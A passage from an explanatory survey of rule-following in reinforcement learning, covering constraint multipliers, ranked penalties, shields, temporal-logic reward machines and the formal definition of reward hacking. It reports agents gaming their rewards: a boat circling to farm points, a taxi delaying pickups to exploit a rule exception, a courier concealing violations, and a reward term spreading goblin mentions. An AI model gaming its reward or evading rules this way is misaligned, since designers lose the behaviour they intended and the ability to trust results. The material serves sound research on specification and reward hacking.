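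In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), an agent running a simulated power plant had to follow demand while keeping temperatures within limits. Early in training, it followed demand closely but broke the limits. As the multipliers grew, it learned to stay within the limits and follow demand when feasible. It ended with fewer and smaller violations than agents trained with fixed weights. Small fixed weights of 0.1 and 0.2 left violation costs high.

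The right multiplier depends on facts the designer may not know. Suppose roadworks close the permitted route on 20% of days. Crossing gains the courier 14 on those days and 4 on others, so the best policy uses its whole 10% allowance during roadworks, crossing on half of those days. The matching multiplier is 14. If roadworks happen on only 5% of days, the courier can cross on all of them and has half its allowance left for ordinary days, so the matching multiplier is 4. In both cases the designer sets the same 10% limit, and training finds the multiplier.

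### When the right multiplier selects no policy

Without roadworks, the multiplier for a 10% limit is also 4. At that price the courier is indifferent between the two routes:

| Fixed λ | Best policy for the penalized reward | Trips across the lawn | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Always cross | 100% | 14 |
| 4 | Any mixture of the two routes | 0% to 100% | 10 to 14 |
| 5 | Never cross | 0% | 10 |

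At λ = 4, the policy that the designer wants, with 10% crossings and a return of 10.4, ties for best with every other mixture, including one that always crosses. Training with a fixed weight of 4 therefore does not teach the robot to cross on 10% of trips.

This may seem to conflict with a well-known theorem that Paternain, Chamon and colleagues proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019). For each λ, there is a highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy can reach. The lowest of these values across all λ is never below the best return within the limits, and the difference between the two is the duality gap. The theorem states that the gap is zero if rewards are bounded and some policy stays strictly within every limit.

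For the courier, the highest value is 14 − 0.9λ when λ is below 4 and 10 + 0.1λ when it is above. It is lowest at λ = 4, where both formulas give 10.4. The constrained optimum is also 10.4, so the gap is zero.

The proof relies on mixing policies. If one policy has a high return and many violations, and another has a low return and few, then some policy achieves any given weighted average of their returns and violations. The best return therefore cannot fall below the straight line between two achievable points as the limit changes. The cosine example doesn't allow mixing because it requires a single x. If the solver could toss a fair coin between 0 and π/2, sin x and cos x would both average 0.5, which is better than the cos x of 0.87 at π/6.

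So the theorem gives the right value but does not always identify the right policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the remaining time as possible elsewhere, in a specified place. With both multipliers at their correct value of 1, every place earns the same reward, so all policies tie. With other values, the agent either stays in one region for ever or spends too little time in at least one of the two.

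Training with an adjustable multiplier handles ties by switching between policies. Suppose the courier's multiplier λ starts at 0 and is updated after every trip, with η = 1. Each crossing raises it by 0.9 and each permitted trip lowers it by 0.1. The robot crosses on its first five trips, which brings λ to 4.5, and then takes the path until λ falls below 4. From then on it crosses once in every ten trips. The robot meets the limit in the long run only because it keeps switching policies. If a designer stops training and installs the latest policy, the robot will either always cross or never cross.

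Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore treat the multiplier as part of the agent's state and keep updating it after training, so that it records how far the agent has exceeded its limits. They prove that, under stated conditions, the agent meets the limits in the long run and achieves close to the best possible return.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can represent any policy. A neural network can represent only some, which reopens the gap, although Paternain and colleagues show that the gap is small if the network can closely imitate any policy. Many networks cannot, because they output only an average action and perhaps a spread around it. Such a network cannot send a courier across the lawn on 10% of trips and along the path on the rest, because the average of the two directions is a third route. The theorem also assumes that the environment's probabilities are fixed. *Rectified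 Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows that the gap can be greater than zero if the limit has to hold for the worst case within a range of possible probabilities.

### Violations while the multiplier settles

A multiplier that starts low may overshoot after it rises, and until then the agent can violate the constraint freely. When Achiam and colleagues trained the ant with an ordinary adjustable multiplier, the ant stayed roughly within its limit until about the 350th round of training. It then learned to run, and its costs rose too fast for the multiplier to keep up. The researchers also tried starting the multiplier at 1,000 in two simpler environments, which prevented violations but could substantially reduce the reward.

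Constrained Policy Optimization calculates a new multiplier from scratch at every update and looks for the largest gain in reward that keeps the estimated cost within the limit and the new policy close to the old one. In theory, the cost can exceed the limit only by an amount that shrinks with the size of the update. The practical version relies on approximations, so it includes a safety margin, made by adding the estimated probability of entering an unsafe state soon to the cost. In the paper's experiments, the method held the cost close to its limit, while the ordinary multiplier often corrected too much or too little.

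Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, improved the multiplier with ideas from control engineering. The ordinary update reacts only to accumulated violations, so it responds late and keeps the penalty high after the violations have stopped. They added one term for the size of the current violation and another for how fast it is changing, which reduced the resulting oscillation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) presents a controller that includes both earlier versions as special cases. It reduced oscillation further in simulations, but its developers have not yet applied it to real robots.

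*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the instability to the objective used to set the multiplier λ. For a fixed policy with average cost c and cost limit d, that objective is λ(d − c), a straight line in λ. The best λ therefore jumps from zero to its maximum as soon as the cost crosses the limit, even if the cost estimate is exact. The paper proposes adding a curved term so that the penalty stays at zero within the limit and rises smoothly beyond it.

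### A limit on averages is a ration

Even a perfectly trained courier with a 10% limit breaks the rule on purpose. It does so when a violation adds the most reward, and it stops only when it has used up its allowance. This kind of limit suits something like fuel consumption, but not a rule against deleting a user's files, where nobody wants to allow any violations.

If the limit is zero, the theorem's condition fails because no policy can have fewer than zero violations. The multiplier also can never fall, because the measured violations are never below the limit. This does no harm in the simple courier problem, where any multiplier above 4 gives the right policy. But if gusts of wind push the robot onto the grass on 1% of its permitted trips, the only policy with zero violations is to stay at home.

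The designer could allow for accidents by setting the limit at 2%. The courier would then have about 1% left over, and its best policy would be to use that for deliberate crossings. The cost function assigns the same cost to a crossing caused by a gust of wind as to a short cut, so the limit can't allow accidental crossings without also allowing deliberate ones.

Averages can also hide when and where violations happen. Achiam and colleagues discount future costs as they do future rewards. With γ = 0.99, a violation on the hundredth step counts about 0.37 times as much as one at the start, so an agent can reduce its measured cost by breaking the rule later. An average limit of 0.1 violations per episode also allows ten violations in one episode out of a hundred. Some researchers therefore aim for safety in every state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement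 Learning* (2026), for example, uses a network to supply the multipliers.

### Ranking violations above reward

Another approach avoids trading task reward against penalties. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) trains an agent to estimate separately the task reward and the violation penalties that follow each action. The agent keeps only the actions with the lowest expected penalty, then picks the one among them with the highest expected task reward.

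At the start of a trip, the courier expects one violation if it crosses the lawn and none if it takes the path or stays put. It rules out the lawn, then chooses the path because the path returns 10 and staying put returns 0. If roadworks close the path, the courier stays put, whether the parcel is worth 20 or 2 million.

Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty doesn't matter under ranking, because multiplying the penalty by any positive number multiplies every policy's expected violation total by the same number and so leaves the order of the policies unchanged. Neufeld also cites a result that, if some policy obeys all the rules, some finite weight makes an ordinary weighted sum select the same policies as the ranking. With ranking, the designer doesn't have to find that weight, or find it again whenever the task rewards change.

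Ranking lets even the smallest risk of a violation outweigh any amount of reward. With gusts of wind, the courier expects 0.01 violations from the path and none from staying at home, so it never leaves. To soften this, Alcaraz proposes a tolerance δ (delta). The agent keeps every action whose violation estimate is within δ of the lowest, then chooses among them by reward. With δ = 0.05, the courier would consider the path again and still reject the lawn. The tolerance also stops the agent from discarding a good action because of a tiny error in its estimates.

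Alcaraz tested both versions on a simulated taxi in a 10-by-10 grid. The taxi had to collect a passenger without driving on the pavement, speeding or stopping on the road. A separate program decided whether each rule applied, after weighing arguments on behalf of a taxi company and the police. For example, a taxi may stop on the road, but not if there is a parking space nearby. In the first test, the strictly ranked taxi learned to avoid violations and earned 77 out of a possible 79 points. In another test, a short cut across the pavement would have saved time. The strictly ranked taxi avoided it, but a taxi with a tolerance of one violation took it, trading a violation for time as the ranking was meant to prevent.

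Ranking the rules above the task cannot fix a faulty exception in the rules. When the taxi lost no reward for waiting before it had a passenger, it learned to delay the pickup until evening, because the rules then excused speeding for a late passenger. It earned the maximum reward without violating any rules, a behavior Alcaraz calls norm avoidance.

### Blocking forbidden actions

A designer can also leave the reward alone and block forbidden actions. A shield is a program between the agent and its environment that removes these actions from the agent's choices. The shields Neufeld describes use formal rules and a simplified model of the environment to keep the agent out of unsafe states. A simpler filter checks only whether each action breaks a rule in the current state. It needs no model, but it can act too late. For instance, blocking the final move onto the grass doesn't help if the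 courier is already sliding towards it on ice.

Neufeld compared a filter with weighted and ranked rewards in a small version of the video game *Pac-Man*. The player wins by eating 11 pellets and can earn 200 extra points by eating a ghost, which the rules forbid. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games:

| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
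| Task reward only | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Weighted or ranked penalty | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Task reward only, with filter | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Weighted or ranked penalty, with filter | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The weighted and ranked agents learned the same policy, so they share a row. Both still ate a ghost about once in seven games. Ranking violations first guarantees obedience only if the agent's estimates are accurate, and these agents had not learned to avoid every situation where they would eat a ghost.

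The filter stopped the violations, but it made an agent that had trained without regard to the rule play badly, because it interrupted plans that included eating ghosts. Neufeld compares this to a car that has to turn back at the gate of a private road when it could have taken another route from the start. The agents trained with penalties had learned to plan around the rule, so the filter rarely had to intervene. They ate only one ghost, by accident, when Pac-Man ran into it just as it became edible.

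### What each method needs

The methods fail in different circumstances, as the courier's hardest case shows. Here it carries the urgent parcel, worth 2,000, while roadworks close the path:

| Method | What the designer sets | What the method needs | What the courier does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | The weight λ | A correct violation signal and a bound on what a violation can gain | Crosses unless λ exceeds 1,994 |
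| Limit on average cost | The limit d | A correct violation signal and a multiplier that settles, or keeps updating in use | Crosses if it has allowance left |
| Ranked estimates | The order, and any tolerance | A correct violation signal and accurate estimates | Stays put |
| Shield | The forbidden actions or states | Complete rules, and a model if it must look ahead | Stays put |

The first three methods all learn from a violation signal, so a monitor that misses violations weakens each of them. A shield has to recognize a violation before it happens, which is harder. For example, a program can easily stop a coding agent from writing to a protected folder, but it would struggle to tell in advance whether new code will leak private data.

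Someone also has to supply the rules. Alcaraz's taxi depended on handwritten rules and exceptions. Writing exceptions by hand scales badly, so the thesis describes an algorithm for extracting them from data. Neufeld's system could check whether an action was compliant, but it gave every violation the same penalty, so an agent that had already broken one rule could not learn to choose the less serious of two further violations.

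*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) notes that Lagrangian methods dominate among agents that learn without a model of their environment, but formal guarantees remain hard to obtain. Methods that offer such guarantees often rely on restrictive conditions, such as starting from a policy that already obeys the rules.

Recent studies each compare only some of the options. Ramirez and colleagues compared fixed weights with adjustable multipliers, but on classifiers rather than agents. Alcaraz compared strict with tolerant ranking, but tested neither against a penalty or a constraint. The experiments support using adjustable multipliers rather than a coarse search for fixed weights when the designer can state an acceptable level of violations. For a rule with no acceptable level, the results from Neufeld's small game support training the agent to plan around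 the rule and then adding a filter to catch the remaining violations.

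## Can every rule be written as a reward?

A rule against crossing a lawn is easy to write as a reward, because a single move onto the grass breaks it. Other rules concern the order of events, consistency between several choices, or what to do once something has gone wrong. For some of these rules, no assignment of rewards to states and actions makes the right behaviour, and only that behaviour, earn the most reward.

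### What a reward can single out

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, distinguish the task that a designer has in mind from the reward that conveys it to the agent. They define three kinds of task:

| Kind of task | What the designer specifies | Example for the courier |
|---|---|---|
| Set of acceptable policies | Which policies are good enough | Any route that avoids the grass |
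| Ordering of policies | Which policies are better than which others | The permitted route above staying put, and staying put above crossing the lawn |
| Ordering of trajectories | Which individual runs are better than which others | A safe delivery within 30 steps above reaching the gate within 20 |

A reward expresses a task if its returns match the task's specification. If the specification is a set of acceptable policies, those policies must tie for the highest return and all others must earn less. If it is an ordering, the returns must rank all the policies in that order, not just put the right one first. A penalty of 5 makes the permitted route best, but crossing the lawn still has a higher return (9) than staying put (0), which is why the courier crossed when roadworks closed the path. Only a penalty above 14 produces the whole ordering in the table.

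For each kind of task, Abel and colleagues prove that some examples have no matching reward. Suppose the courier passes two corners, and at each it can keep to the left or the right side of the street. The rule is to stay on one side throughout, and either side will do. Call the rewards for left and right a_L and a_R at the first corner, and b_L and b_R at the second:

| Route | Return | Follows the rule |
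|---|---|---|
| Left, left | a_L + b_L | yes |
| Right, right | a_R + b_R | yes |
| Left, right | a_L + b_R | no |
| Right, left | a_R + b_L | no |

Whatever the four rewards are, the returns of the two compliant routes have the same sum as the returns of the other two. The compliant routes therefore cannot each have a higher return than both of the others. Abel and colleagues give an example with the same structure, and also mention the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid.

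The designer could settle for rewarding "left" at both corners. A reward can always make one route best by rewarding each action on it. But the courier then loses the freedom to pick whichever side suits the delivery.

Abel and colleagues also give a procedure for deciding whether a suitable reward exists. A policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards, where the weights are the expected discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state. If the designer knows the environment, a program can calculate these weights for every acceptable policy and for every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state. It then solves for rewards that give all the acceptable policies equal returns and the others returns at least ε (epsilon) lower, with ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is positive, the program has found a suitable reward; otherwise, none exists.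 For the two corners, the largest ε is zero.

Such cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward, and the share with one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

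These results assume that the reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. If the state at the second corner records which side the courier chose at the first, the designer can penalize switching sides.

### From a sentence to a reward

The rule "Ring the bell before you enter" also needs a record of whether the courier has rung. If the state contains only the courier's position, a deterministic policy must always take the same action at the door, so the courier either enters without ringing or rings forever.

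Temporal logic helps designers work out what the state has to record. Its most common form, linear temporal logic (LTL), builds formulas from facts that are true or false at each step. G means "always", F means "eventually", X means "at the next step", and "a U b" means that b must eventually become true and a stays true until then. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) gives examples from standard control problems, such as "G up" for keeping a pole upright and "F goal" for getting a car to the top of a hill.

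To translate the doorbell rule, the designer first picks two facts that a program can check at each step, "ring" and "enter". A first attempt at the formula is

(not enter) U ring

This requires the bell to ring eventually, so a courier that stays at home breaks the rule. If staying at home is acceptable, the formula needs a second option:

((not enter) U ring) or G (not enter)

The English sentence doesn't make clear which formula the designer means. *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2019) deals with this by giving each run one of three statuses. A run fulfils a "before" rule if both acts happen in the right order, violates it if the act that should come second happens too soon, and is otherwise neutral.

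The next step is to turn the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads the events one at a time and remembers only what matters for the rule. Attaching rewards to its moves makes it a reward machine, a device that Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018:

| Machine's state | Event | Machine's next state | Added reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not rung | ring | Rung | 0 |
| Not rung | enter | Broken | −λ |
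| Not rung | anything else | Not rung | 0 |
| Rung | anything | Rung | 0 |
| Broken | anything | Broken | 0 |

The agent then trains on pairs of an environment state and a machine state. "At the door" becomes "at the door, not rung" and "at the door, rung", and the courier can learn a different action for each. The reward again depends only on the current pair and the action, so ordinary training methods work. If ringing takes one move, a courier that rings gets a return of 9 and one that walks straight in gets 10 − λ, so any λ above 1 makes ringing best.

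The machine reads events rather than positions, so the designer can reuse it at any house where a program can detect the bell and the entry. A language-model agent needs less help with memory because its state normally includes the transcript so far. It can check there whether it ran the tests before submitting its code, so only the program that computes the reward needs the automaton.

### When the best-paid policy breaks the rule more often

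Some rules have no deadline. For example, a robot may have to keep returning to its charging point for as long as it runs. The usual measure of success for such a rule is the probability that an endless run satisfies it, and the policy with the highest reward may not be the one most likely to satisfy the rule.

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 each time it returns to the charger. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) compares two policies for making this kind of progress. The first always makes progress every ten steps. The second either makes progress at every step or never makes any, with equal probability. The first averages 0.1 per step and the second averages 0.5, so training favours the second.

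They also found a flaw in an earlier method that splits a rule into several rewards. In their example, four rooms form a square and the robot starts in one corner. It must never enter the opposite corner, and it must eventually settle in one of the other two rooms. Each move takes it to one of the two adjacent rooms at random. The robot can always satisfy the rule by moving once and then staying put. The earlier method had a separate reward for settling in each of the two acceptable rooms. A robot trained on only one of these rewards leaves the other acceptable room whenever it lands there, and risks entering the forbidden corner. If both moves are equally likely, it satisfies the rule only two-thirds of the time.

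Hahn and colleagues solved both problems by using a suitable type of automaton and ending runs at random. Whenever the robot makes the progress that the rule requires, the training program has a small probability of ending the run with a reward of 1. A robot that keeps returning to the charger forever is certain to receive the reward eventually, however slowly it moves, while one that takes the gamble receives it half the time. They prove that if the probability of ending the run is low enough, the policy with the highest expected reward also has the best chance of satisfying the rule. How low it must be depends on the environment, which the agent does not know in advance. If some policy satisfies the rule with certainty, any probability between 0 and 1 works in theory. They tested the method on 21 small models, the largest with 122 states, and confirmed the results with a separate program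 that had full knowledge of each model.

Discounting distorts even simple prohibitions. Suppose one policy has a 10% chance of breaking a rule immediately and never breaks it afterwards, while another is certain to break it once, on step 300. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a penalty of λ per violation, the expected discounted penalty is 0.1λ for the first policy and about 0.05λ for the second, so the second is penalized less even though it is certain to break the rule. Raising λ doesn't help, because it multiplies both penalties.

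In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove that no discounted reward avoids this problem in every environment. If the designer fixes the reward without knowing the environment's probabilities, the wrong policy will earn the most reward under some probabilities, even if the reward depends on the whole history. They also show that a prohibition can be translated exactly into a reward if the agent maximizes its long-run average reward instead. The agent receives 1 for every step while the rule is unbroken, and 0 for every step after that. The expected average reward then equals the probability of never breaking the rule.

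No average-reward machine that reads only events can express a rule such as "keep returning to the charger", because a robot can satisfy the rule with very rare visits and so earn a low average. Alur and colleagues left open whether a machine built for a particular set of states could do better. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) cites later work that found a translation to average rewards that preserves the best policy.

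### What a limited number of attempts can teach

A correct translation does not guarantee that an agent can learn the rule. Yang, Littman and Carbin describe a state with two actions that usually leave the agent where it is. With a small probability p, one action leads to the goal and the other to a dead end, and the agent doesn't know which is which. It can only guess until it has seen one of these rare moves. To have a 90% chance of learning a good policy, it needs at least about 1,600 attempts if p is one in a thousand, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since the agent doesn't know p, no fixed number of attempts is enough for every environment.

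Yang, Littman and Carbin prove that this problem affects every temporal-logic rule except those that can always be decided within some fixed number of steps. For all other rules, no algorithm can guarantee with high probability a nearly optimal policy after a number of attempts that depends only on the size of the environment and the accuracy required. They also ran existing algorithms on the two-action problem, and the number of attempts needed rose steeply as p fell.

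Alur and colleagues independently proved the same for permanent prohibitions. In training, a spot where the courier never slips onto the grass looks the same as one where it slips once in a million steps, but over an endless run the courier is certain to slip at the second spot. Such guarantees are possible with discounted rewards, because late events hardly affect the return.

Yang, Littman and Carbin cite methods with guarantees that hold when the designer knows the smallest probability of any possible move, or how long the environment takes to settle into a steady pattern. Another method estimates how far its policy might be from the best one, but this estimate may be too loose to be useful.

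A fixed time limit removes most of the difficulty. With γ = 1, the designer can give a reward of 1 at the end of the episode if the agent followed the rule and 0 if it didn't, so the expected return equals the probability of compliance. Language-model agents are usually trained with a length limit and no discounting, so any rule about a single run can be written as a reward if a program can check the finished transcript for compliance. Rules about many runs together are still a problem. For example, when the courier could cross the lawn on at most 10% of trips, no fixed penalty produced the right mixture of routes.

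### Credit for partial success

To give an agent more to learn from than a final 1 or 0, Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, present a tool called SPECTRL that also rewards partial success. A user might write

achieve (reach q; reach p) ensuring (avoid O and fuel > 0)

for a drone that has to photograph something at q and return to its owner at p, without hitting the building O or running out of power. SPECTRL builds an automaton that remembers which places the drone has reached. It also keeps four scores: how close the drone came to q, how close it came to p, its smallest distance from the building, and its lowest fuel level. The score for a completed run is the lowest of the four. For example, scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5 give 0.3. A drone that hits the building cannot score above 0, however well it does otherwise.

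Unfinished runs earn partial credit for progress towards the next place, and more credit for each stage completed. The developers prove that this extra credit does not change which policy is best if the environment has no randomness. Their trained agents succeeded at least 97% of the time on every test task.

When outcomes are random, a graded score can favour the wrong policy. Suppose one drone always follows the rules, but barely, and scores 0.1 every time. Another scores 0.5 on 80% of its runs and hits the building on the rest, scoring 0. The reckless drone averages 0.4, so an agent trained only on this score will learn to fly recklessly.

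Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, rank the requirements. For a self-driving model car, safety means not hitting the walls, the target is to complete a lap, and comfort includes smooth steering and moderate speed. Each requirement gets a score from 0 to 1 in the current state. Each score is then multiplied by the scores of everything ranked above it. With one requirement of each type, the total is

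Ψ = safety + safety × target + safety × target × comfort

The safety score is either 0 or 1, so a collision reduces the whole total to zero. The agent receives 1 for reaching the target, plus the change in Ψ (psi) at each step. Berducci and colleagues compared this reward with several others, running each trained policy for 50 episodes. These are the rates of joint success, ignoring comfort:

| Task | Ranked requirements | Experts' own reward | Weighted sum, most weight on safety | One formula for the whole task |
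|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 73% | 74% | 75% | 32% |
| Following another car | 99% | 97% | 81% | 12% |
| Landing a spacecraft | 91% | 72% | 91% | 0% |
| Walking on flat ground | 96% | 99% | 43% | 45% |
| Walking over obstacles | 85% | 29% | 3% | 0% |

The ranked reward performed best or nearly best in every task, and its advantage was greatest in the hardest one. The walker trained on a single formula met the safety rule in 98% of its runs over obstacles but never reached the end.

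A crash lowers the agent's expected return because it ends the episode, and with it any chance of reaching the target. The ranking itself does not penalize a crash, because the added term is potential-based and the underlying reward is given only for reaching the target. Rules that an agent can break without ending the episode would therefore lack the protection that termination provides.

The car's steering and speed commands were smooth 70% of the time with the comfort requirements and 32% without them, but the requirements also made it spend much more time below the minimum speed. One possible reason is that, as in the humanoid experiment by Jeon and colleagues, the agents trained with γ = 0.99 but the shaping formula doesn't discount the potential. An agent therefore receives slightly more reward by staying in states where Ψ is high.

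A designer can also turn a formula into a hint that the agent is free to ignore. Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks*, describe a cleaning robot with the advice "always keep the human in view", because rubbish tends to appear near people. Following this advice strictly would let rubbish pile up elsewhere. In their experiments, potential-based rewards built from imperfect advice sped up learning and still led to the best policy, while a shield that enforced the same advice kept the agent from learning that policy. When the advice was correct, the shield did at least as well as the shaped rewards.

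### Rules from an outside authority

The person who sets a rule may not have designed the agent. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) study this case in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, where the agent and the rule-setter observe different features of the same world. For example, the courier might track only its position and its parcel, while the building's owner has a sensor on the doorbell. The rule-setter writes the rules in temporal logic, using their own features. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that, under general conditions, the agent can learn its task while conforming to these rules as much as possible.

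The courier needs to know whether it has met the condition for entering, even if it doesn't know what a doorbell is, so the authority has to provide the automaton's state as well as the reward. This kind of bolt works through learning and does not block forbidden actions, so its penalties have to be large enough to deter them.

### Duties that begin with a violation

Some duties apply only after an agent has broken another rule. Logicians call them contrary-to-duty obligations. For example, the courier must keep off the lawn, but if it does cross, it must report the damage. Suppose a crossing costs a flat penalty of 5 and a report takes two moves:

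| Behaviour | Flat penalty of 5 for crossing | With a further penalty of 3 for an unreported crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted route | 10 | 10 |
| Cross and report | 7 | 7 |
| Cross and stay silent | 9 | 6 |

Under the flat penalty, the permitted route is best, so the reward seems to work. But if a gust of wind pushes the courier onto the grass, the courier does better to stay silent, because it has already lost 5 points and would lose 2 more by reporting. The further penalty makes reporting worthwhile. A bonus for reporting could do harm. With a bonus of 6, crossing and reporting would return 13, so the courier would cross the lawn to report it.

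The doorbell machine has the same weakness. Once it reaches "Broken", nothing the courier does changes the added reward, so the courier has no incentive to go back and ring. To create that incentive, the designer would have to split "Broken" into "not yet put right" and "put right", and penalize the courier for finishing in "not yet put right". Each independent duty of this kind can double the number of situations the automaton has to distinguish. The designer also has to decide how serious each violation is.

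Alcaraz observes that logic-based systems can work out an agent's duties but often struggle in uncertain environments where every option breaks some rule. Agents that learn from penalties cope better with such environments, but nobody can be sure what they have learned. The simulated taxi combined the two approaches, but the thesis leaves formal guarantees to future work. Researchers are also trying to reduce the work of writing specifications by hand. For example, *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (2025) aims to have a program improve a human-written specification.

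## What happens when a reward term misses what its designer meant?

A designer can choose a sensible weight, put a rule in the right form, and still reward behaviour they didn't intend. OpenAI described a mostly harmless case in April 2026. To train a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could choose, it used a reward term meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style, but the term also favoured answers that mentioned goblins.

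### How the goblins spread

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained after GPT-5.1 launched that the model had become oddly overfamiliar. Staff checked its verbal habits and found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common.

The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they appeared. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Its written instructions were to use playful language, which explains part of the difference. OpenAI then compared training answers that used the creature words with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with those words higher.

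That doesn't explain why goblins also turned up in other answers. OpenAI's explanation has five steps:

1. The reward term favoured a playful style, and some of the answers it favoured mentioned goblins.
2. Training made such answers more common under the Nerdy instructions.
3. Goblin mentions also rose in answers without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion, although OpenAI applied the reward only to Nerdy answers.
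4. OpenAI reused answers written by its models as examples for further training.
5. The models imitated these examples and became more likely to mention goblins.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward term and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5, which was already in training by then, never had a Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, that begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

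The evidence for the third step is that the two rates rose together. OpenAI does not report training a model without the Nerdy reward for comparison. The later steps have firmer support because staff found many goblins and gremlins in the examples used to train GPT-5.5. A model that has already learned a behaviour can pass it on through its answers even after the designer removes the faulty reward term.

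### The boat that never finished

An older case is simpler because the whole reward was wrong. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing.

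The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored about 20% more than human players. No boat could score as much by completing the course normally, so more training would not have sent the agent to the finish.

DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. A potential-based version would have made circling worthless. But the designers would also have needed a reward for finishing, because potential-based shaping alone gives no policy an advantage over any other.

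### When can a proxy never mislead?

The goblin reward and the boat's score both went up while the thing their designers cared about did not. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer could rule this out. They compare a proxy with the true reward, which measures what the designer actually wants. The two are "hackable" if there is some pair of policies, π and π′, for which

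J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is a policy's expected return. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising its return can never lower the true return. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable proxy may ignore some differences that matter.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable as long as the robot doesn't choose rooms at random. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning both other rooms, which the owner values more. Roughly, a proxy stays unhackable only if all the details it leaves out together matter less than any detail it includes.

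The first proxy is unhackable when the robot makes definite choices, but it becomes hackable when the robot can choose at random. A robot that cleans only the attic has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time has a lower proxy return, 0.9, but a higher true return, 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If the agent may use any random policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. The argument is easiest to follow for an agent that can toss a weighted coin at the start and then stick to one policy:

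1. Suppose the two rewards are unhackable and neither gives every policy the same return. Then some policy is best under both, and some policy is worst under both.
2. By following the best policy with probability p and the worst otherwise, the agent can achieve any return in between.
3. Take any other policy π. Suppose it matches the mixture with p = 0.4 on true return, but the mixture with p = 0.6 on proxy return.
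4. The mixture with p = 0.5 then has a higher true return than π and a lower proxy return, so the rewards are hackable after all.
5. The two values of p must therefore be equal for every policy, which means that both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

A separate proof covers agents that choose each action at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy reward doesn't help either.

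The result changes if the agent has only a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones in a small environment. A useful unhackable proxy then always exists, as long as the policies don't all behave alike. Such a proxy can be found by gradually changing the true reward towards one that would reverse the order of two policies. Two policies must tie before they change places, so stopping at the first tie gives a proxy that loses a distinction without reversing any. Language models usually sample their words from a probability distribution, so this exception usually doesn't apply to them.

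Under this definition, even a penalty that produces the right behaviour can be hackable. For example, with the courier's penalty of 5, the permitted route earns the most reward, but crossing the lawn still earns more than staying put.

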